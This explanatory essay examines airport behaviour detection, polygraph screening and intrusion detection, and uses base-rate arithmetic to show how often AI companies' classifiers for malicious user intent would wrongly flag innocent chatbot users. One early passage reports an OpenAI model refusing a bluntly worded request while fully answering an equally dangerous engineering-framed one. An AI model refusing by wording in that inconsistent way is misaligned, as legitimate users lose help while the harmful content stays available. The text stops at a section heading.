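# What behavioural screening programmes teach about inferring malicious intent in AI users

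## What screening for intent tries to infer

Behavioural screening means watching what people do and say to pick out the few who mean harm. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million on one such programme between 2007 and 2012, and by the end had some 3,000 officers reading passengers' behaviour at 176 airports. Those figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Companies that run AI chatbots now attempt something similar with intent classifiers, which are automated systems that label a message, a conversation or a whole account by what the user is probably trying to do.

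Neither the airport officer nor the classifier can see a person's purpose, so both rely on indicators, which are observable cues such as a gesture, a phrase or a series of requests. Somebody decided beforehand that these cues go along with malicious intent, meaning a person's aim to cause serious harm. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on exactly what the screen is looking for, which the word "intent" describes only loosely.

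### Four different targets

A tenant who has lost the key might ask an AI how to open an ordinary door lock without it. An apprentice locksmith, a novelist, someone deciding which lock to buy, or a burglar might ask the same question in the same words, so reading the words more closely won't identify the burglar.

A screen can judge the harmfulness of the content, that is, how much damage the information could do in the wrong hands. This is the same for all five senders. It is fairly low for the lock question and high for a detailed weapons recipe, even if a chemistry teacher is asking. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue for training OpenAI's models mainly on this target, by penalising unsafe answers instead of teaching the model to sort requests by the user's apparent aim. To show why, they open with an example in which o3, an older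 OpenAI model, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise and the other began with a blunt "tell me how". The model answered the first in full and refused the second, although a complete answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

Screening can also try to infer the aim behind a single request, which does differ among the five senders. Yuan and colleagues still needed to classify intent for their evaluation, so they had a model sort prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", their term for requests that seem legitimate but could do harm depending on the detail supplied. The model saw only the prompt. They concede that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier tended to call arguable cases malicious. Intent also remains part of their policy, under which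 a user who announces a wish to blow up a building is refused even general information that anyone else could have.

The wording of a request gives some information about the user's aim, but the user can easily change it. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI admits that a thief could use the second answer too, and treats that as misuse by the person, to be dealt with through action against the account. When a request is ambiguous, the model should assume best intentions.

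Screening can also try to infer a person's settled intent, which lasts longer than any one request. The TSA's strategic plan dedicated behaviour detection to "finding individuals with the intent to do harm", which the agency called "mal-intent" for short. Someone can type something vile in a bad moment without meaning it, while a person determined to do harm can send only dull, practical questions for months. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message may look harmless alone while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse.

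The last target is future conduct, which the public cares about most. It does not follow from settled intent, because people with violent plans lose their nerve or never get a weapon, and other people act with hardly any planning. In one Canadian case, OpenAI correctly judged that a user had broken its rules, but that did not settle whether the user would commit violence. The company banned the user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. It did not tell the police because it did not see "credible and imminent planning" in the account, as O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to a Canadian minister. The account holder later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge.

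Engineers easily switch between these targets, sometimes within one instruction. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model acting as a judge to assess how far a query poses a risk by requesting dangerous information, which is a question about content. The judge must then express the result as a score for "user intent", from benign through dual-use to malicious. A toxicologist's query about a poison could rate high on the first and zero on the second, but the judge can give only one score. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) separates the judgments more cleanly in one of its set-ups, where the model writes a sentence on what the user is trying to achieve and gives a separate label of harmful or safe. The sentence is still a guess from the text, but a reader can see which judgment went wrong.

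### From indicator to action

Screening usually happens in stages. A first check that takes little effort selects people for a second that takes more. A flag is an unverified positive result from the first check. A referral sends the flagged person to a further stage, such as a search, human review or police involvement.

TSA's programme at American airports, which GAO reports ended in fiscal year 2017, screened passengers in two stages. In the first, two officers watched the queue and chatted briefly with passengers, looking for clusters of behaviour that suggested stress, fear or deception. TSA estimated that observing an average passenger took less than 30 seconds. Each indicator carried points, and passengers who reached the threshold went to the second stage, which lasted 13 minutes on average. There the officers searched the passenger and their bags, checked their documents and made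 casual conversation while watching for more cues. If the passenger scored further points, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police, who could question, detain or arrest the passenger, let them go, or decline to come.

AI services start screening with software. OpenAI runs classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists over what users write, and also takes reports from other users, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, because OpenAI acknowledges that the automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the account (the user may appeal) or escalate the case to a deeper investigation. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Some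 actions happen without human review. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that repeated endings may lead to a temporary pause of the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

Each stage of screening has a different target. A blocklist responds to content, a reviewer considering a ban has to judge what the user was trying to do, and an investigator deciding whether to call the police has to predict what the user will do next. Good performance at one stage is therefore weak evidence of good performance at another. Airport screening had an extra step at the start. Officers looked for signs of an emotion such as fear, which many travellers feel, and treated it as a sign of a plan to do harm.

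How much a company needs to know about the individual also depends on what it intends to do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the hypothetical case of 1,000 users who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should explain what not to mix and why. Claude should be more hesitant if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making such gases, and it should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would do harm. This kind of reasoning can set a policy for a given wording without anyone having to decide what a particular sender wants. It can't justify a ban or a police referral, because those require a claim about the particular person affected.

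### How to score a screen

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have malicious intent. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the share with malicious intent is far higher than it would be at a real airport or among real chatbot users.

| | Malicious intent | No malicious intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
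| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the trait, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the screen flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that the screen does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%, so the false positive rate is 10%.

To judge how seriously to take a flag, a reviewer needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 80 of 170, or about 47%, so more than half of the people flagged are innocent, even though the screen catches four in five of the guilty and clears nine in ten of the innocent. This happens because the innocent group is nine times larger, so wrongly flagging a tenth of it produces 90 false flags, more than the 80 true ones. With a lower base rate, the positive predictive value falls further, even if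 the screen works exactly as before. Selecting 170 people at random would find about 17 true cases, so the screen finds about 4.7 times as many. This ratio is called lift, and it can be high even when most flags are wrong.

Filling in a table like this requires knowing the truth about all 1,000 people, including the 830 whom nobody looked at again. Real programmes almost never know this, so they tend to use a proxy outcome, a measurable event such as an arrest that stands in for the outcome that matters. According to GAO's summary, JASON, a group of scientific advisers, objected in a 2008 review for the US Department of Defense that studies had treated success in catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in catching terrorists. The group also found no scientific evidence for using bodily signs of fear or nervousness to infer intent or future behaviour.

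A screen is reliable if the same case gets the same verdict on another day or from another screener. Agreement between screeners is called inter-rater reliability. A screen is valid if its verdicts track what they are supposed to track. Validity requires reliability, because if two officers reach opposite verdicts on the same passenger, one of them must be wrong. But reliability falls well short of guaranteeing validity. Officers ordered to flag everyone in red shoes would agree almost perfectly, but they would learn nothing about terrorism. The airport programme had trouble with both. Of 25 officers whom GAO interviewed, 21 called some of the indicators subjective, which is a worry about reliability. GAO also objected that the available evidence did not support using the indicators to find threats at all, a validity problem that would have remained even if every officer had applied them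 identically.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. Four human annotators checked the labels and accepted 100% of the benign and malicious ones and 97.8% of the dual-use ones. That is excellent reliability, but most of the hard-to-read cases had been removed before the annotators started. A language model wrote the prompts, a second model checked their apparent intent, and the researchers discarded any set that still failed this check after revision. More importantly, none of the prompts came from a user with a purpose of their own. The labels describe how a text comes across, which is enough to test whether a model adjusts its answers to the framing, but not to show that a classifier trained to reproduce such labels would recognise a dangerous person.

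### How the airport and the AI service differ

An airport officer has half a minute to assess a stranger, but can see the person, check a passport and search a bag. An AI service has the full text of what the user wrote, possibly over months, but rarely knows who wrote it. Anthropic states that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves or their intentions. OpenAI has to predict whether a user is under 18, and sends adults whom it misjudges to an outside firm to prove their age, Bot Mutiny reports. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the perpetrator had a second ChatGPT account. According to O'Leary, the company discovered it only after the perpetrator's name became public, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. The long history that makes text attractive as evidence may therefore be incomplete.

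The other difference is that chatbot users sometimes just say what they want to do, whereas few passengers tell an officer that they are planning an attack. Anthropic's example is a user who asks how to whittle a knife, which is fine unless the user says it is for killing their sister. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. In another Florida case, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, a deputy who read two months of his messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The former girlfriend had also kept screenshots of his harassing messages to her, so the police did not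 have to rely on the chat logs alone. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

Even in that case, some of the inference remained uncertain. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that the man had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. Other people write similar sentences as fiction, as a sick joke or to see how the machine responds, and a careful attacker has every reason to avoid writing them. Long histories and frank statements could make intent easier to infer from text than from a face in a queue, but only evidence can show whether they do, and by how much.

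## How base rates limit what a flag can mean

In the invented example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom had malicious intent, about 47% of the screen's flags were correct. If only one of the 1,000 had malicious intent, fewer than 1% of the same screen's flags would be correct.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the exact relationship between the base rate and the positive predictive value. Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f, and pick a person at random from the screened population. The chance that this person is a true case and gets a flag is s × p. The chance that the person is innocent and gets a flag anyway is f × (1 − p). A flag can't arise in any other way, so the positive predictive value is the chance of a true flag divided by the chance of any flag:

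positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of true flags for each false one. Dividing s × p by f × (1 − p) gives:

odds that a flag is right = p / (1 − p) × s / f

The term p / (1 − p) depends only on who is in the population. The screen contributes only the term s / f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Vrieze's lecture slides, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (2016), describe a medical test with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.75. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. In a clinic where 25% have it, the chance is 74%.

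### Why people misread a positive result

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) used Bayes' rule to argue that clinicians go wrong when they predict rare outcomes, such as suicide, from fallible data. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the two had noticed colleagues confusing the chance that a patient with some diagnosis shows a certain sign with the chance that someone with the sign has the diagnosis. It is easy to make the same mistake about chatbot users. Even if nearly everyone who plans a shooting asks about guns, it doesn't follow that many of the people who ask about guns are planning a shooting.

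Meehl and Rosen also proposed that, to be useful, a psychological test should produce more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone. They complained that researchers "virtually never" reported base rates, so nobody could check whether a test met this standard. Vrieze's slides show a scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, failing to meet it. In a group where 16% of people had the condition, one cut-off on the scale classified 74% of the group correctly. Declaring everyone free of the condition would have been right for 84%.

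Medical training does not reliably stop people from neglecting base rates. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) describe a study of 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School. The participants had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, given that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half answered 95%. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2% if the test never misses a case.

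Their discussion of the "cab problem" is closer to a reviewer's situation. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness, who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, says the cab was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%, but people typically answer 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy. When the experimenters left out the witness, almost everyone correctly answered 15%. So people can use a base rate, but they tend to ignore it once they have specific evidence about the case, which is what an alarming chat transcript gives a reviewer.

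People did take some account of the base rate when it suggested a cause. When they were told that the two companies were the same size but that green cabs had 85% of the accidents, their median answer was 60%, presumably because they now thought of the green drivers as reckless. Reviewers might therefore benefit more from knowing why most alarming chats are harmless (people write thrillers and make sick jokes) than from seeing a percentage, although these experiments did not involve content reviewers.

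### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A US National Research Council committee estimated the results of polygraph screening for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. It then set the pass mark in two ways.

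| Threshold | Result | Spies | Non-spies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to limit false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the sensitive threshold, 0.5% of the people who fail are spies. With the strict one, the share rises to about 5%, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing all 10,000 without testing anybody would classify 99.9% correctly, so the polygraph fails here by Meehl and Rosen's standard. That standard is arguably too harsh for security work, since it counts a missed spy and a wrongly suspected clerk as equally bad, but it does show that high overall accuracy means little when the target is rare.

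A pass is not very informative either. Passing the strict version lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The National Research Council worried that agencies would still treat a pass as clearance and relax their other precautions.

These figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The committee considered an index of 0.90 highly unlikely in real screening. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examinee knows exactly what the question refers to. An employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know what counts as revealing it.

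Better accuracy would help less than one might expect. The committee varied the accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, and found that the base rate mattered most by far. One of its examples was a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of the deceivers. When the police use this test on suspects who already have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty, but the figure falls to 0.4% when an employer uses it to find spies in a group where one person in 1,000 is a spy. Success in criminal investigations is therefore very weak evidence that the same test is fit for screening.

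The committee concluded that agencies faced "an unacceptable choice" between suspecting too many loyal employees and missing too many threats. It advised them, if they used the polygraph for screening at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Medicine often follows a quick screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that no such second test existed for the polygraph.

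### From employees to log files

Computers make the problem worse because they record so many harmless events. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Hackers attempt perhaps two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records show signs of an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that never misses an intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records.

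Missing some intrusions barely changes this. At that false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusive records is still right in 58% of its alarms. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, however, even the perfect detector is right in only about 2% of its alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises only how many malicious users its classifier catches leaves out the more important number, its false alarm rate.

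### A worked example with 100 million accounts

Suppose an AI service has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of the account holders are planning serious violence. The company runs an intent classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be remarkably accurate for a judgment about someone's plans. All these figures are illustrative.

The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, or about 100,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to planners.

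So the company adds a second stage, such as a human reviewer or a slower model, which looks only at the flagged accounts. This stage has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It keeps 720 of the 900 true cases and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones, so about 42% of the remaining flags are right. But the two stages together miss 280 of the 1,000 planners, compared with 100 for the classifier alone.

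The rise from under 1% to 42% assumes that the second stage clears 99% of the innocent accounts that the first stage wrongly flagged. Those accounts are unusual, because they belong to crime novelists, teenagers testing the limits and historians of terrorism. If the second stage uses the same text and cues as the first, it may well clear 99% of ordinary users but only 90% of these. About 10,000 false flags would then remain along with the 720 true ones, and the share of flags that are correct would fall to about 7%.

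Vrieze notes that independent, valid evidence is ideal but rare, and that correlated tests are hard to combine because the correlation may differ between people with the condition and people without it. So asking a second language model to reread the chat is a weaker check than getting a different kind of evidence. In the Florida case, the former girlfriend's screenshots were valuable partly because they did not come from ChatGPT.

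The company could also screen fewer accounts. Suppose it runs the original classifier on only 100,000 accounts, which somehow include all 1,000 planners. It still flags 900 planners, but now only 99 other accounts, so about 90% of flags are right.

| Procedure | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 100 million accounts | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
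| Two stages, independent errors | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |
| Two stages, repeated errors | 720 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| One stage, 100,000 accounts | 900 | 99 | 90% |

Narrowing 100 million accounts to 100,000 without losing a single planner would itself take an extraordinary screen. If the smaller group contained only half of the planners, about 82% of flags would still be correct, but 550 of the 1,000 planners would go unflagged. Narrowing works best when the reason for suspicion comes from outside the system, for instance when a frightened relative reports someone. Police narrow the group this way when they give a polygraph test to suspects instead of to the whole town.

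The example applies the 99.9% to accounts, but a classifier may well run on each conversation. If an innocent user has 100 conversations in a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the user has a 9.5% chance of at least one. Across the whole service, about 9.5 million innocent accounts would be flagged. In practice the errors would cluster among the same users, which lowers the number of accounts flagged but means the novelist is flagged repeatedly.

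Another option is to raise the threshold. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches at least a given number of suspicious attributes. Once that number exceeds what an innocent person would match by chance, false positives fall very quickly, and the positive predictive value approaches 100%. But the system also ends up flagging almost nobody, so the paper treats this limit as mainly theoretical. The model suits cases where innocent matches arise independently, but someone writing a novel about a bomber would match a dozen attributes for one innocent reason.

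### How a screen can be both powerful and usually wrong

The one-stage classifier beats chance by a factor of almost 900, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Of the 100,899 accounts it flags, 900 belong to planners. Picking the same number of accounts at random would find about one.

The positive predictive value equals the lift multiplied by the base rate. Here the base rate is one in 100,000, so even a lift of 892 gives a positive predictive value of only 0.9%. Similarly, the strict polygraph threshold has a lift of about 49, yet 95% of its flags are wrong. Lift is useful for deciding where to send a limited number of reviewers, but the positive predictive value matters more to someone a reviewer is about to accuse.

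Many AI tools have little lift. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. If 2% of references are fake, a flag from GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, is right 4.0% of the time, only twice as often as picking references at random. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fakes but raises far fewer false alarms, so its flags are right 9.3% of the time. The ranking of the tools stays the same at any base rate, so a company can find out which of two classifiers gives more trustworthy flags without knowing how many malicious users it has, though it still won't know how far to trust either.

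### How sure one has to be before acting

A flag that is right 1% of the time can still be worth acting on, depending on the action. Let q be the probability that the flagged person is a true case. Let B be the benefit of acting if the flag is right and C the cost of acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Acting brings an expected gain of q × B and an expected loss of (1 − q) × C, so it pays when

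q × B > (1 − q) × C, which rearranges to q > C / (C + B).

Vrieze considers a suicidal patient who has a plan but denies intending to carry it out, and takes the risk of suicide to be about 1%. With made-up weights of 100 for hospitalising someone needlessly and 225 for failing to hospitalise someone who then dies, the threshold for admission is 31%, so the hospital should not admit the patient. With weights of 1 and 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so the hospital should admit the same patient on the same evidence.

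The table below applies the rule to four ways an AI service could respond to a suspected planner. The harms and benefits are again invented, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if wrong (C) | Benefit if right (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag for later comparison | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Give a more cautious answer | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Ban the account | 200 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Refer the person to the police | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% |

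By these thresholds, the one-stage classifier, at 0.9%, justifies a log entry and a more careful answer. The two-stage system with repeated errors reaches 7%, which isn't enough for a ban. If the errors are independent, it reaches 42%, which is enough for all four responses. The thresholds are value judgments, so readers will and should disagree with them. But even with different thresholds, a company can't use a single "malicious" label for everything from a log entry to a call to the police.

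Some details could shift these thresholds a lot. Logging one person seems to do almost no harm, but a permanent record of 100,000 innocent people as possible killers is a privacy risk. A ban achieves less if the user opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Comparing an action with doing nothing overstates its benefit when a milder step is available. If an hour of further review would settle most doubtful cases, a referral should have to produce better results than that review.

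Computer security researchers have looked for similar middle courses. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that so few users are hackers that, even with a good detector, a flagged user may still be more likely innocent than not. Acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to both. For an AI service, waiting helps if later signals bring new information, but ten flags on ten chapters of the same novel amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

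### Does a catastrophic harm justify any number of false alarms?

Higher stakes lower the threshold for acting on a flag, and the National Research Council agreed that catching a spy is worth more when the threat is more serious. If the harm is a massacre or an engineered pandemic, B is enormous, the threshold C / (C + B) is close to zero, and even a tiny probability seems to justify action. The formula therefore seems to support acting on every flag, but that argument is only partly right.

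Taken literally, though, the argument makes the classifier unnecessary. In the worked example, 100 planners remain among the roughly 99.9 million unflagged accounts, about one in a million. If B is more than a million times C, the formula justifies acting against those accounts too, and so against every user. Nobody would ban or report 100 million people, so nobody believes that B outweighs C by that much for a ban or a police referral. The ratio may be that high for a much milder measure, such as withholding a weapons recipe from everybody. Anthropic's one-user-in-a-million rule for Claude follows this logic without using an intent classifier.

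The argument also treats C and B as fixed, but both change with the number of flags. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flags, the first round of review takes about 17,000 hours, or nine or ten full-time staff for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the company passes every flag to the police and each takes 20 hours to investigate, the investigations would occupy more than 1,000 officers full-time for a year, taking them away from all other work.

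Reviewers also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and steel mills suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited old advice to burglars to break in while the building is in normal use, since the guards will then be accustomed to false alarms. Suppose that the company loosens its classifier to catch 95% of planners instead of 90%, which produces ten times as many false flags, and that the overloaded reviewers now recognise 60% of the true cases instead of 80%. The system as a whole then finds 570 planners, down from 720, even though the classifier flags more of them.

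Standard benchmark scores can hide this danger. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests whether language models can find employees who threaten their own company, using synthetic records. Two models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had the same F1 score of 0.80 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value). But DeepSeek wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary activity and escalated three people, while Llama wrongly flagged 81.3% and escalated 41. A security team that bought Llama because of its F1 score would investigate nearly everyone.

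Loss of trust is harder to measure. The National Research Council feared that screening would lower morale, drive away good employees and discourage others from applying, and so could damage the national security it was meant to protect. An AI service might lose the frank conversations that its classifier depends on. People who would have talked about their violent thoughts may keep quiet, or switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can see what they write.

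A better argument for screening that flags mostly innocent people is that it may deter the guilty. The committee thought polygraph tests probably had some value in deterring violations and prompting admissions, even at agencies where almost nobody failed. But it attributed this value to people's belief in the test, which can be strong whether or not the test works. Deterrence might therefore justify running a screen, but it gives no reason to think that a person it flags is guilty.

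### When nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations need a base rate, and nobody has a good one for planned violence among chatbot users. Estimating it by counting the classifier's flags would give about 100,900 planners in the worked example, around 100 times the true number, because nearly all the flags are errors.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this problem for language models that label content on a platform. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are false. Missing some true violations matters much less, because it lowers the estimate only by the share missed. The paper adds that its false positives were mostly borderline material, so an inflated count still reflected content that was unpleasant for users. That is a fair defence when the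 aim is to measure bad content, but a poor one for reporting somebody to the police, because a joke about murder can come close to breaking a content rule without its writer being close to committing murder.

In principle, a company that knows its error rates can correct the count. If s is the share of planners who are flagged, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of accounts that belong to planners, then the share of all accounts flagged equals s × p + f × (1 − p). So p equals the flagged share minus f, divided by s − f. For rare harms, this correction is extremely sensitive to small errors in f. If the true false positive rate is 0.1% but the company measures it as 0.099%, the corrected estimate would be about 2,100 planners when there are really 1,000. If the company measures it as 0.101%, the estimate would be below zero. Measuring an error rate that precisely would take a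 very large validation sample.

Using a base rate from a different setting is also risky. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions, sensibly reports its results at a base rate of 8% instead of an artificial even split. That figure comes from malicious user queries, which the paper acknowledges are different from the model misbehaviour being predicted. It calls a monitor informative if at least 70% of its flags are right and it misses at most a quarter of cases. A monitor that just reached 70% at a base rate of 8% would be right about once in 3,700 flags at a base rate of one in 100,000.

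Rough bounds are still possible. The National Research Council noted that one major spy had come to light among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and reasoned that even if the real number of serious threats were ten times the number reported, the base rate would be very low. A company can also ask how common planned violence would have to be for a flag to justify a given response. The classifier in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 900, so its flag alone would meet the 33% threshold for a police referral only if at least one account in about 1,800 belonged to someone planning serious violence. If that rate seems absurdly high, the company can conclude, without knowing the true rate, that the flag isn't enough by itself.

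What a flag means also depends on the type of harm. The committee observed that careless talk about classified matters, including "pillow talk", is probably far more common than espionage, so a polygraph result means different things for the two. The next table shows results for the same hypothetical classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, at several base rates.

| Base rate | False flags per true flag | Share of flags that are right |
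|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 111 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% |

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster and one in 100,000 to someone planning violence, and a company has an equally good classifier for each. Then 47% of the fraud flags are correct, compared with 0.9% of the violence flags. If the company pools them as "malicious intent", it can truthfully report that about 31% of its flags are correct. But nearly all the correct flags are for fraud, and a reviewer who applied the 31% figure to a violence flag would overestimate its chance of being correct by a factor of about 35.

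## Laboratory studies of people judging lies

TSA's officers looked for signs of deception on the theory that a passenger planning an attack has something to hide. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people can tell when a stranger is lying. Unlike a security agency, the psychologists know who lied, because they told participants whether to lie.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, the experimenter tells some volunteers (usually students) to make true statements on camera and others to make false ones. The topic may be an opinion, a feeling, or something the speaker has just seen or done. Other volunteers then watch the recordings and judge whether each statement is true or false. Half of the statements are lies, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

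Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which people judged whether speakers were lying, with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements lasting a little under a minute. The judges had no special equipment or training and didn't know the speakers. On average they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, partly because they were inclined to believe people.

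If a verdict of "lie" counts as a flag, it has a sensitivity of 47% and a false positive rate of 39%, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.2. If one passenger in 1,000 lies to an officer, about 1.2 of every 1,000 passengers whom such a judge flagged would be lying, which is barely better than choosing passengers at random.

Accuracy varied little between experiments. Of the 292 groups of judges who gave true-or-false verdicts, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60% correct, and the best averaged 73%. The extreme scores came mostly from groups that made few judgments, as one would expect if they were due to luck. In the largest study, 161 people made 10,304 judgments and got 54.3% right.

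Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more honest speakers. According to Bond and DePaulo, the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, and much less in their ability to tell lies from truths. A high catch rate may therefore reflect distrust rather than skill.

Judges who watched silent video had essentially no ability to tell lies from truths, and were right 50.5% of the time. They were right 53.0% of the time with sound alone and 54.0% with sound and video together.

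### How much liars give away

In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and other colleagues looked at the speakers instead of the judges. They collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. On average, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, and they told less convincing stories. But many behaviours had little or no visible link to lying.

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, picked out the cues from that analysis that researchers had studied at least ten times, and the table below gives some of them. The effect size, d, is the difference between the average liar and the average truth-teller, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary anyway. The last column converts d into the chance that the cue correctly identifies the liar in a random pair of one liar and one truth-teller, assuming that the cue follows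 a bell curve in both groups.

| Cue | Studies | Effect size (d) | Identifies the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars give fewer details | 24 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Liars seem more nervous | 16 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Liars speak in a higher pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Liars fidget more | 14 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Liars move their feet and legs less | 28 | 0.09 | 53% |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

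The figures for feet and legs, eye contact and smiling are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result for feet and legs fits poorly with an influential 1969 theory by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who predicted that the feet and legs would give liars away most, because people control them least.

Even the better cues may be weaker than they look. A 1981 analysis found a very large effect size of 2.26 for vocal pitch, but by 2003 the figure had shrunk to 0.21. Levine also points to hand movements, for which one analysis found no effect across 951 people in 29 studies, while a later analysis of 308 people in five studies found a highly significant effect of 0.38. He concludes that cue findings tend to shrink, vanish or reverse as evidence accumulates.

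One probable reason is that a small experiment can reach statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. Journals prefer significant results, so the published estimates come out too high. The simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* suggest that this selection, together with small samples, has greatly inflated many published effect sizes for deception cues.

### Do judges look for the wrong things?

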